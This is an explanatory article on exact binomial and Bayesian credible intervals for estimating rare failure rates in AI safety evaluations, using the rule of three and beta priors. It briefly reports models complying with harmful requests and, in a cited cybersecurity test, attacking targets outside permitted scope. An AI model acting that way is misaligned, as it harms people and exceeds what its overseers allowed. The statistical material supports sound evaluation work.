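# Bayesian and exact binomial intervals for rare failures in AI safety evaluations

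## Failure rates, trials and intervals

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something its developers want it to do rarely or never. The tester sends the model several hundred or several thousand prompts, a judge marks each response as acceptable or not, and the tester reports the share that were unacceptable. For recent models that share is often very small, and sometimes it is zero. A count of zero does not show that the model never fails, because a model that fails on average once in ten thousand prompts would nearly always get through a few hundred without a failure.

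Exact binomial intervals and Bayesian credible intervals are two long-established statistical methods for turning a number of failures and a number of trials into a range for the underlying failure rate. They rest on different reasoning, but both depend on assumptions that AI evaluations often break.

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 harmful requests, collects one response to each, and the judge marks none as a failure. What can the evaluator conclude from 0 failures in 300 trials?

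### From prompt to count

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical evaluation. The company sent the model single requests that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, and graded whether each response helped with the requested harm. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time on its own and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions before the user's message. The failure rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%.

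Other evaluations follow the same pattern. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a test with several thousand prompts in six languages, in which a separate model graded whether Grok assisted or refused. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists 400 items for this widely used public test, and a classifier judges each reply safe or unsafe.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the failure rate, p, as the probability that a judge labels a model's response to a prompt harmful. The model builds its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The judge, which can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, then maps the response to 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless.

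A **trial** is one run of a model on one prompt or scenario, which a judge scores as failure or no failure. The **failure rate** is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated population of prompts and responses ends in failure. A **clean result** is an evaluation in which the judge scored no trial as a failure.

Chance enters a trial through the choice of prompt and the sampling of the response. Nazeri and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so only the sampling is left to chance. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports non-zero failure probabilities when testers ran the same prompts repeatedly under the same settings. Failures still occurred at a rate of about 5.5% when the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, was set to zero. A model that handles a prompt safely once may therefore fail on it in another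 trial.

A tester may want to know how a model does on one particular list of prompts, or how it would do on the much larger set of prompts that the list resembles. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards institute, treats these as separate quantities that need separate calculations, and says evaluators often fail to make clear which one they are estimating. The running example is about the larger set. It assumes that the evaluator drew the 300 requests independently and at random from a wider population of similar requests, an assumption that real evaluations rarely come close to meeting.

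The definition of the failure rate includes the word "stated" because small changes to the prompts can change the rate a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity challenges and looked for attacks on targets outside the permitted scope. The model misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model therefore has no single failure rate, since the rate depends on the instructions and also on the judge. A stricter judge counts more responses as failures.

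The failure rate also depends on what the tester counts as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that the model had given a response more harmful than a reference refusal in four cases. Those four cases are prompts, so the resulting rate of 1.2% is per prompt. Nobody can calculate the share of responses that were harmful from what Anthropic published, and that share matters because users receive individual responses. Kaur makes a similar point about human attackers. An expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial of an attack campaign, and counting it as a hundred trials makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

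### The binomial model

To get from a count to a failure rate, an evaluator needs a description of how failures arise. The standard one is the **binomial model**. It assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of trials n in advance, that every trial has the same probability p of failure, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for another. The probability of seeing exactly k failures is then

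P(k failures) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. For a clean result, k is zero and the formula shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ: every trial has to avoid failure, and each does so with probability 1 − p.

With n = 300 the formula gives these chances:

| True failure rate | Chance of 0 failures in 300 | Chance of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
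| 1% | 4.9% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 2.9% |

A result of no failures in 300 trials is therefore evidence against a failure rate of 2%, since a model with that rate would almost never pass them all. It barely distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. More trials would help distinguish lower rates, but the same problem would remain at rates lower still. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a comparison between a model before and after extra training meant to make it safer. Two thousand runs per model typically produced no failures. The testers could set an upper limit on each model's failure rate, but they could not tell whether the training had made failures rarer.

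Under the binomial model, k and n contain all the information from the trials about p, so it does not matter whether a single failure came on trial 3 or trial 290. Statisticians call this property sufficiency. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses it to reduce repeated trials of a model on one test item to a single count.

Trials can share a failure rate even when requests differ. Some requests in the population may have a 20% chance of producing a failure and others almost none. As long as the evaluator draws requests at random and runs each once, every trial has the same chance of failure before the draw, equal to the population average. If the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of prompts, each prompt keeps its own rate and the binomial formula is slightly wrong. For a given average rate, the formula overstates the chance of seeing no failures, so an upper limit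 based on it is too high, which is the safer direction for an error.

The other two assumptions, that n is fixed in advance and that trials are independent, are more dangerous. An evaluator who keeps testing until the numbers look good has not fixed n. If 300 prompts consist of ten variants each of 30 templates, they are unlikely to be independent, and zero failures can then be much weaker evidence than the table indicates.

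### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

The observed failure rate in the running example is 0 ÷ 300, or zero. An interval gives the range of true rates that the evaluator still considers compatible with that count. The two main kinds of interval have different meanings.

A **confidence interval** is a range calculated from the observed counts by a fixed rule. The rule's **coverage** is the share of repeated experiments in which the range would contain the true failure rate. A 95% rule has coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is. This holds only if the rule's assumptions hold, so a 95% interval that wrongly assumes independent trials may have much lower coverage.

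A **credible interval** starts with a **prior**, a probability distribution that expresses what the evaluator believes about the failure rate before seeing any trials. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the failure count to give an updated distribution, the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, so given the prior and the trials, the failure rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Because the interval depends on the prior, two evaluators who start with different beliefs can report different intervals from the same 300 trials.

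People routinely read a confidence interval as if it were a credible interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" and attributes it to confusing what is true before the data arrive with what is true afterwards. Before the experiment, there is a 95% chance that the interval will contain the true rate. Afterwards, the interval is two fixed numbers, and the true rate is either between them or it isn't. The paper also partly blames the name, since "confident" in its everyday sense describes a belief, and suggests that "coverage procedure" would have been more accurate.

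A valid 95% rule can still be wrong every time it is applied to a test with no failures. Suppose a testing firm uses such a rule, which tells it to report a failure rate below 1% after 300 trials without a failure. If every model the firm tests has a true failure rate of 2%, about one evaluation in 430 will show no failures by chance, and every one of those reports will be false. The rule is still valid because a model with a 2% failure rate so rarely produces this result. To work out how likely a particular failure-free report is to be right, the firm needs to know how failure rates are distributed among the models it tests, which is the information a prior supplies. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, makes the general point that an interval with a 95% probability of containing the truth requires assumptions beyond those behind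 a confidence interval.

Training does not seem to stop people from misreading confidence intervals. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found misunderstandings in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience. Miller and Ulrich suggested that respondents in one survey might have interpreted its statements in an unusual but correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that nothing in the data supported this. Either way, most readers of a safety evaluation will take "We are 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%" as a probability about the model being tested, which is a mistake if the number came from a confidence procedure.

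Both kinds of interval can be two-sided or one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% error for true rates above the range and 2.5% for true rates below it. In safety work, the concern is nearly always that the failure rate is higher than claimed, so it makes sense to allow the whole 5% for true rates above the limit. The result is an **upper bound**, a single limit below which the failure rate is said to lie. From here on, "upper bound" means a one-sided 95% bound unless another level is given. The top end of a two-sided 95% interval is in effect a 97.5% upper bound, so it is higher than the 95% upper bound. This is one reason two reports on the same count can give different limits.

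### Where the usual formula breaks down

Most people who have taken a statistics course know one formula for the uncertainty in a percentage. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, the normal distribution. Write p̂ for the observed failure rate. The two-sided 95% interval is then

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

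Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that several recent works recommend or use this formula for testing language models. It works well enough when a model fails a third of the time on a few thousand prompts, but it is unreliable when failures are rare.

If a model fails in 0 of 300 trials, the observed rate p̂ is 0, so the expression under the square root in the Wald interval is also 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would prove that the model never fails. The interval would be the same after 10 trials without a failure as after 10,000.

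One failure in 300 trials causes a different problem. The observed rate is 0.33% and the margin is 0.65%, so the interval runs from −0.32% to 0.99%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. The condition that Bowyer and colleagues give for this overshoot implies that, with 300 trials, the lower end is also negative for two or three failures and becomes positive at four.

Cutting off the negative part of the interval doesn't fix it, because the upper end is also wrong. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5% would show one failure or none in about 6% of evaluations of this size. A two-sided 95% interval should exclude a rate as too high only if the chance of a count this low at that rate is 2.5% or less, so the interval should include 1.5%, but the formula gives an upper limit below that.

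The formula is unreliable for rare failures because it estimates the spread from the observed rate, which is often zero. The estimated spread is then also zero, even though the true rate remains uncertain. The bell curve also fits poorly because it is symmetric, while the distribution of a count that averages one or two failures is concentrated near zero, with a long tail to the right. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, 74% of evaluations with 300 trials will have no failures (see the table above). Each of these gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so the coverage of this "95%" interval cannot exceed 26%. Bowyer and colleagues also found in simulations that the formula's coverage fell short.

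Published results can give the same false impression. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports how often several models refused harmless requests. Every percentage in that table has a ± margin, even the 0.01% (± 0.01%) for an earlier model, except the 0% for Fable 5.1 without added instructions. Whatever method Anthropic used for the margins, that zero is also uncertain because it came from a finite number of prompts. To quantify the uncertainty, an evaluator has to use the binomial formula instead of a bell-curve approximation and find how high the true rate could be before zero refusals became too unlikely to believe.

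## The Clopper-Pearson bound and the rule of three

Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for this calculation in 1934. Statisticians call the result the Clopper-Pearson interval. They also call it the exact interval because it uses the binomial distribution itself.

### Testing one candidate rate at a time

Take the running example of no failures in 300 trials, and pick a candidate for the true failure rate. If the rate were 2%, the chance of a clean result would be only 0.2%, so the evaluator rejects 2%. At 0.5% the chance is 22%, which is unremarkable, so 0.5% stays in. The evaluator does this for every possible rate and keeps those that give a clean result at least a 5% chance. Because the chance falls steadily as the candidate rate rises, the surviving rates form an unbroken range that starts at zero. The top of that range is the upper bound, where the chance is exactly 5%:

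(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or 0.99%

If the model failed k times, the evaluator instead works out the chance of k failures or fewer. Write α for the allowed error, which is 0.05 for a 95% bound. The upper bound U is the solution of

C(n, 0)·(1 − U)ⁿ + C(n, 1)·U·(1 − U)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k)·Uᵏ·(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α

A lower limit L comes from the opposite tail of the distribution. Here the evaluator rejects rates so low that k failures or more would be surprising:

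C(n, k)·Lᵏ·(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + … + C(n, n)·Lⁿ = α

A two-sided interval uses both equations with α/2 on the right-hand side of each, so that the total probability of error is at most α. If there were no failures, no rate is too low to be consistent with the data, so L is zero. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes the procedure as inverting a test, since the interval consists of all the rates that a binomial test would not reject.

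With one or more failures the upper equation has no neat solution, but software can solve it through the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. To see the connection, imagine that each trial draws a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and fails if the number is below p. The model then fails k times or fewer exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is at least p. That number follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The upper bound is therefore the point with 95% of this distribution below it:

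U = the (1 − α) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

L = the α quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

This is a single function call in a spreadsheet or statistics package. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the upper formula to limit how often a guardrail, a model that screens requests for attacks, lets an attack through. In that paper, n is the number of malicious examples and k is the number the guardrail missed. The calculation assumes, as the binomial model does, that the malicious examples are independent random draws from the attacks of interest.

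### The rule of three

When there are no failures in n trials, the upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n), which at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so p is about 2.996/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, repeated in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), is a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan) that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%.

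Medicine needed the rule of three because clinical studies, like AI safety evaluations, can end with no observed failures. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) noted that the usual approximate methods fail when a study finds no adverse events, and that such studies did not commonly report an interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember 3/n when colleagues claimed zero mortality from a new operation.

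Eypasch and colleagues recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. The rule always slightly overestimates the exact bound. At n = 30 it gives 10% instead of 9.5%, and the gap soon becomes negligible as n grows. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact formula for a detector of AI-written text. To get the upper bound on the detector's false alarm rate below 0.1%, an auditor would need 2,995 human-written documents with no false alarms, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

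The 3 applies only to 95% confidence and one kind of failure. At 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. It must also be larger if an evaluator checks the same trials for several kinds of failure and wants one statement covering every kind that did not appear. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) give a simple corrected bound, ln(M/α)/n, where M is the number of kinds, in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. For 20 kinds of failure and 300 trials, the bound is 2.0%, twice the usual one. M must include the kinds that did appear, because otherwise the results determine the size of the correction and coverage drops below the stated level.

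The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule overstates risk even more when people combine several bounds. Suppose a model has no failures in two separate 300-trial evaluations, each testing for a different kind of failure. Adding the two bounds gives an upper limit of 1.99% on the sum of the two failure rates. But the chance of seeing no failures in either evaluation falls below 5% once the two rates add up to more than 1.0%, so the simple sum is about twice as high as it needs to be.

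### One-sided and two-sided limits at zero

For 0 failures in 300 trials, standard software may give an upper limit of 1.22% instead of 0.99%. Both are correct, but 0.99% is the one-sided 95% limit, and many programs calculate a two-sided 95% interval by default. With no failures, the upper end of that interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Two laboratories with the same failure-free result could therefore publish limits that differ by almost a quarter.

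The literature often blurs the distinction between one-sided and two-sided limits. Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the upper limit of "the 95% confidence interval" without mentioning that it is one-sided. In their work on harmful responses, Nazeri and colleagues do the opposite. Their formula for a prompt with no harmful responses uses α/2, as a two-sided interval requires, but they call the result a one-sided bound. They work at 99% confidence, so their limit is actually a 99.5% upper bound. For 300 trials it would be 1.75% instead of 1.52%. This errs on the safe side, since it makes the model look slightly worse than the evidence requires.

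The evaluator has to choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the count. Using a two-sided interval when there are failures and a one-sided bound when there are none breaks the guarantee. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%. There is a 4.9% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the one-sided upper bound of 0.99% falls below the true rate. There is a further 1.1% chance of seeing eight or more failures, in which case the lower end of the two-sided interval lies above 1%. The total chance of error is about 6%, not 5%. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, made this kind of switch from June 2004 until August 2007, when its author noticed the problem and changed it back.

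### How quickly the bound rises

The upper bound climbs faster than the observed failure rate. With 300 trials:

| Failures | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% | 0.01% to 1.84% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% | 0.08% to 2.39% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% | 0.21% to 2.89% |

In 300 trials, the first failure adds a third of a percentage point to the observed rate and nearly 0.6 points to the bound. An evaluation with one failure would need about 476 trials to support the same bound as 300 trials with no failures. The 3 in 3/n becomes roughly 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. These numbers follow no easily remembered pattern, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this loss of simplicity as a main shortcoming of the rule.

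If an evaluator recalculates the limit after every trial, the limit falls gradually while there are no failures and jumps up after each failure. Nazeri and colleagues show this by sampling responses to a single prompt. They saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7, but at 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped. A judge's decision on one borderline response can change the limit by more than half. In an evaluation of 300 trials, the developer could report a limit of 1.0% or 1.6% depending on that decision.

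### Why coverage is at least 95%, and often more

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, gives a short proof of the guarantee for the lower limit. The proof for the upper bound is the same with the direction reversed. The bound falls below the true failure rate only if the evaluator rejected the true rate as a candidate. That happens only when the number of failures is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower had less than a 5% chance. Those counts run from zero up to some cut-off, so the chance of getting one of them is the chance of a count at or below the cut-off, which is under 5% by construction. The proof uses no approximations, so the result holds for any number of trials and any true rate, provided the binomial model is right.

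The chance that the bound falls below the true rate is usually less than 5%, because failures come in whole numbers. With 300 trials and a true rate of 1%, the bound is too low only if there are no failures. This has a 4.9% chance, so coverage is 95.1%. At a true rate of 1.5%, the bound is still too low only if there are no failures, because one failure puts it at 1.57%. But the chance of no failures is now 1.1%, so coverage rises to 98.9%. At 1.6%, the bound is also too low after one failure, and coverage drops back to 95.3%. To keep the chance of error at exactly 5% for every rate, the evaluator would sometimes need to count a fraction of a failure. If the true rate is below 0.99%, the bound can't be too low, because its lowest possible value with 300 trials is 0.99%.

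*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calls the two-sided interval "wastefully conservative" and advises against it unless the user insists that coverage never fall below the stated level. It adds that better exact intervals exist. Thulin agrees that other exact intervals can be shorter but finds that they have odd properties. For instance, the shortest can produce a 90% interval that is not contained in the 95% interval from the same data. Thulin also notes that some regulators require exact intervals, and argues that they are a reasonable choice when the binomial distribution is known to describe the data accurately. That condition is often doubtful in AI evaluations.

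For a clean result, though, the one-sided bound is not wasteful. Suppose a rule reported an upper bound of 0.8% after 300 trials without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.9% has a 6.6% chance of a clean result, and the rule would be wrong every time that happened, so its coverage at that rate could be at most 93.4%. The same argument rules out any bound below 0.99%, so no method that always gives the same answer for the same count can report less and keep the 95% guarantee. An evaluator who wants a lower number from the same clean result has to give up the guarantee or use other information.

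### The mid-P variant

One popular compromise is to count only half the probability of the observed count. For an upper bound, the evaluator adds the chance of fewer than k failures to half the chance of exactly k, and finds the rate at which the total equals α. Statisticians call this the mid-P method. After a clean result, there are no smaller counts to include, and the equation becomes

½ × (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.10^(1/n), or about 2.3/n

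For 300 trials, this gives 0.76% after no failures, 1.36% after one and 2.37% after three. In a comment published alongside Brown and colleagues' paper, Agresti and Coull call an interval built this way "nearly gold standard" for practical use. The interval is very close to the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method.

The lower mid-P bound can fall below the true failure rate more than 5% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 0.8% would get a clean result in 9% of evaluations of this size, and the mid-P bound would be too low for each of those clean results. Mid-P aims for coverage close to 95% for most true rates, rather than at least 95% for every rate. That may suit a survey of many models, but it suits a safety claim less well, because after a clean result the "95%" mid-P bound equals the 90% Clopper-Pearson bound.

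### What the guarantee leaves out

As with any confidence interval, the 95% confidence level can differ greatly from the probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.99%, which depends on the mix of models being tested. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 models, half with a failure rate of 0.1% and half with a rate of 2%. About 372 will have no failures in 300 trials, and the claim "below 0.99%" will be true of 99.7% of those. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the lower rate, about ten models will have no failures, and the claim will be true of about 76% of those, even though the evaluator reports the same bound.

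Mandap and colleagues point out that the bound also does not imply that the next test will have no failures. If the model's failure rate were equal to the 0.99% bound, another 300 trials would produce about three failures on average.

Getting 0.99% as a probability statement requires the prior Beta(1, 0), which heavily favours high failure rates. Few evaluators would choose this prior to describe what they believed about a model before testing it.

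## Beta priors and credible intervals

The usual prior for a failure rate is a **beta distribution**, Beta(a, b), from the same family that gives the Clopper-Pearson limits. The parameters a and b set its shape. If b is much larger than a, most of the probability is on low failure rates. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

### Updating the prior

The density of Beta(a, b) at a failure rate p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Under the binomial model, the probability of k failures in n trials is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

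pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

The product of the prior and the likelihood has the same form as the prior, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The evaluator adds the k failures to a and the n − k passes to b. The average failure rate under the posterior is (a + k)/(a + b + n).

Because of this, people often read a and b as the numbers of failures and passes in imagined earlier trials, so that Beta(1, 1) stands for one failure and one pass. This reading is loose because, as Kerman (2011) points out in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, the size of the imagined sample depends on which prior counts as containing no data. If the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), counts as containing no data, then Beta(3, 1999) stands for 2 failures and 1,998 passes, not 3 and 1,999.

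Bowyer and colleagues recommend the flat prior for small AI evaluations. It gives the posterior Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and standard software can compute the credible interval's limits in one line of code. Some judges give more than two grades, such as refusal, partial help and full help. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@k*, model these grades with the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several outcomes. With either distribution, related prompts make credible intervals too narrow, as they do confidence intervals.

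### Default priors after a clean result

Statisticians have proposed several priors for people who have no particular information about the rate. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, also called the Bayes-Laplace prior. Beta(½, ½) is the Jeffreys prior. Its appeal is that the rule that generates it gives equivalent answers whether the evaluator works with the failure rate or with some transformation of it, such as the odds of failure. Kerman's "neutral" prior is Beta(⅓, ⅓). For 0 failures in 300 trials they give:

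| Prior | Prior chance that the rate is below 0.1% | Posterior | 95% upper bound | Chance that 300 more trials are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | Beta(1, 301) | 0.99% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 2.0% | Beta(½, 300½) | 0.64% | 71% |
| Neutral | 5.7% | Beta(⅓, 300⅓) | 0.49% | 79% |

All three priors are symmetric, so each gives a 50% probability that the model fails on more than half of all trials. A test with no failures leaves almost no probability in that upper half, so the result depends mainly on the prior's shape near zero, where the three differ greatly. The neutral prior puts over 50 times as much probability below 0.1% as the uniform prior does, and its upper bound after the test is half as large.

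A fourth candidate, the Haldane prior Beta(0, 0), represents no imagined trials. It can't be used when an evaluation finds no failures. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the posterior would be proportional to p⁻¹(1 − p)²⁹⁹, and the area under that curve near zero is infinite, so it can't be scaled to total 100%. Replacing the zeros with tiny positive numbers gives a proper posterior, but almost all its probability lies very close to a failure rate of zero, however few trials the evaluator ran.

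The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for k failures in n trials comes from the Beta(1 + k, n − k) distribution. This is the posterior from a Beta(1, 0) prior, which amounts to one imagined failure and no passes. Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues (2014) encountered this prior in *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance*, while working out how to certify deer herds as disease-free when no tested animal is infected. They called it "curiously pessimistic" because it expresses a belief that every animal has the disease.

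When an evaluation finds no failures in 300 trials, the Clopper-Pearson bound is only slightly more pessimistic than the bound from a uniform prior. The uniform prior adds one imagined pass, so its bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for 301 trials, which is 0.990% instead of 0.994%. An evaluator who reports "below 0.99%" can therefore defend it as either a confidence bound or a probability statement based on a uniform prior.

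Hofer and Held (2022), in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, show that the lower Clopper-Pearson limit comes from a different prior, Beta(0, 1), which represents one imagined pass and no failures. The upper limit of a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval therefore includes an imagined failure and the lower limit an imagined pass, which helps explain why the interval is so wide. Bowyer and colleagues describe it as the Bayesian interval with the uniform prior removed. More precisely, the upper limit drops only that prior's imagined pass, and the lower limit drops only its imagined failure.

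### Why the choice matters most when failures are fewest

With a few failures the three priors begin to agree. These are the 95% upper bounds for 300 trials:

| Failures | Uniform | Jeffreys | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.64% | 0.49% |
| 1 | 1.57% | 1.30% | 1.20% |
| 2 | 2.08% | 1.83% | 1.75% |
| 3 | 2.56% | 2.33% | 2.25% |

The uniform bound is twice the neutral bound after no failures, 14% higher after three and about 5% higher after ten. The gap shrinks because the first parameter of the posterior is a + k, where a is 1 for the uniform prior and ⅓ for the neutral prior. This parameter equals a when k is 0, but the choice of a hardly changes it when k is 10.

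If further trials are also clean, they lower the upper bounds but leave the ratio between them almost unchanged. For low rates, the upper bound is roughly a constant divided by n, and the constant depends only on a + k. After a clean result, the constant is 3.0 for the uniform prior, 1.9 for Jeffreys and 1.5 for the neutral prior, which is why Kerman speaks of a "rule of three halves". With 3,000 clean trials, the bounds fall to 0.10%, 0.064% and 0.049%, so the uniform prior's bound is still twice the neutral prior's. Even in a large sample, the choice of prior stops mattering only if enough failures occur.

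### Equal-tailed, highest-density and one-sided intervals

Many ranges contain 95% of a posterior's probability, so there is more than one 95% credible interval. The **equal-tailed interval** leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. The **highest-density interval** contains the failure rates with the highest posterior density, which makes it the shortest. A **one-sided interval** runs from zero to an upper bound at the posterior's 95th percentile.

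Statistical software often gives the equal-tailed interval by default, but this interval is misleading when there are no failures. With a uniform prior and 0 failures in 300 trials, the 95% interval runs from 0.0084% to 1.22%. It excludes every failure rate below about 1 in 12,000, including zero, even though no other result from 300 trials could have supported those rates more strongly. It excludes them only because it leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior distribution by construction. A reader could easily mistake the lower limit for evidence that the model sometimes fails.

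The same posterior's density is highest at zero and falls steadily from there, so the highest-density interval runs from zero to 0.99% and is the same as the one-sided interval. The two differ once there is a failure. With one failure in 300, the highest-density interval runs from 0.01% to 1.57% and the equal-tailed interval from 0.08% to 1.84%.

Highest-density intervals have the drawback of depending on the scale. If the evaluator works with the logarithm of the failure rate, as people often do for rare events, the posterior density after a test with no failures peaks near 1 in 300, and the interval no longer extends to zero. The one-sided bound is the same on either scale and also answers the question safety evaluators ask, so it is the better one to report.

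### The dispute over zero events

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) examined the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* and favoured the uniform prior. Kerman summarises their objection to priors with a parameter below 1: they can influence the posterior too much, especially when the parameter is close to zero. Such a prior has a spike at a failure rate of zero, and the spike remains in the posterior when an evaluation finds no failures. The upper bound is then low partly because the prior already favoured very low rates.

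Heisey and colleagues report that the case for the uniform prior also rested on its predictions. Under that prior, a model that has passed 300 trials has about an even chance of passing another 300. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects a common misreading of the rule of three, that a second experiment of the same size should produce no more than three events. The rule limits the average number of events, and the actual number can be higher. With the uniform prior and 300 clean trials, the chance of three failures or fewer in the next 300 is 94%, and the chance of four or fewer is 97%. The paper therefore suggests a "Rule of Four" for the number of events in the second experiment.

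Kerman objects that the uniform prior pulls estimates towards 50%. With one event in 40 trials, it gives a 73% chance that the true rate is higher than the observed rate, compared with 57% for the Jeffreys prior and 51% for the neutral prior. Kerman set both parameters of the neutral prior to ⅓ so that the true rate is about as likely to be above the observed rate as below it.

This argument works when there is at least one failure, but not when there are none, because the observed rate is then zero and the true rate can't be below it. Kerman concedes that in this case the posterior limits are "essentially arbitrary" unless the prior contains real information. Kerman's remaining argument is the intuition that after n trials without a failure, the rate should very probably be below 1/n. The neutral prior puts the probability of this at 90%, and the uniform prior puts it at 63%. A developer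 may share that intuition, but a sceptical outsider need not, and the neutral prior would give the developer an upper bound half as high as the uniform prior's.

Hofer and Held ranked eleven interval methods with a score that penalises intervals for being wide and for missing the true rate. When they weighted all true rates equally, the equal-tailed interval with the uniform prior did best. When they weighted rates by the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, the equal-tailed interval with that prior did best. The best prior was the one that matched the assumed mix of true rates, so an evaluator choosing between them has to judge what failure rates models like the one being tested tend to have.

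Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that the evaluator should answer that question directly. If reasonable default priors differ this much, none of them is objective. They are also implausible, since nobody thinks that a new medical product has a 50% chance of harming most of its users, or that a model trained to refuse harmful requests has a 50% chance of complying with most of them.

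Their example is the contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. An older agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and they used this rate as the prior mean. They also assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%, five times the old one. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgements. Updating it with the results from the 167 patients gives an upper bound of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

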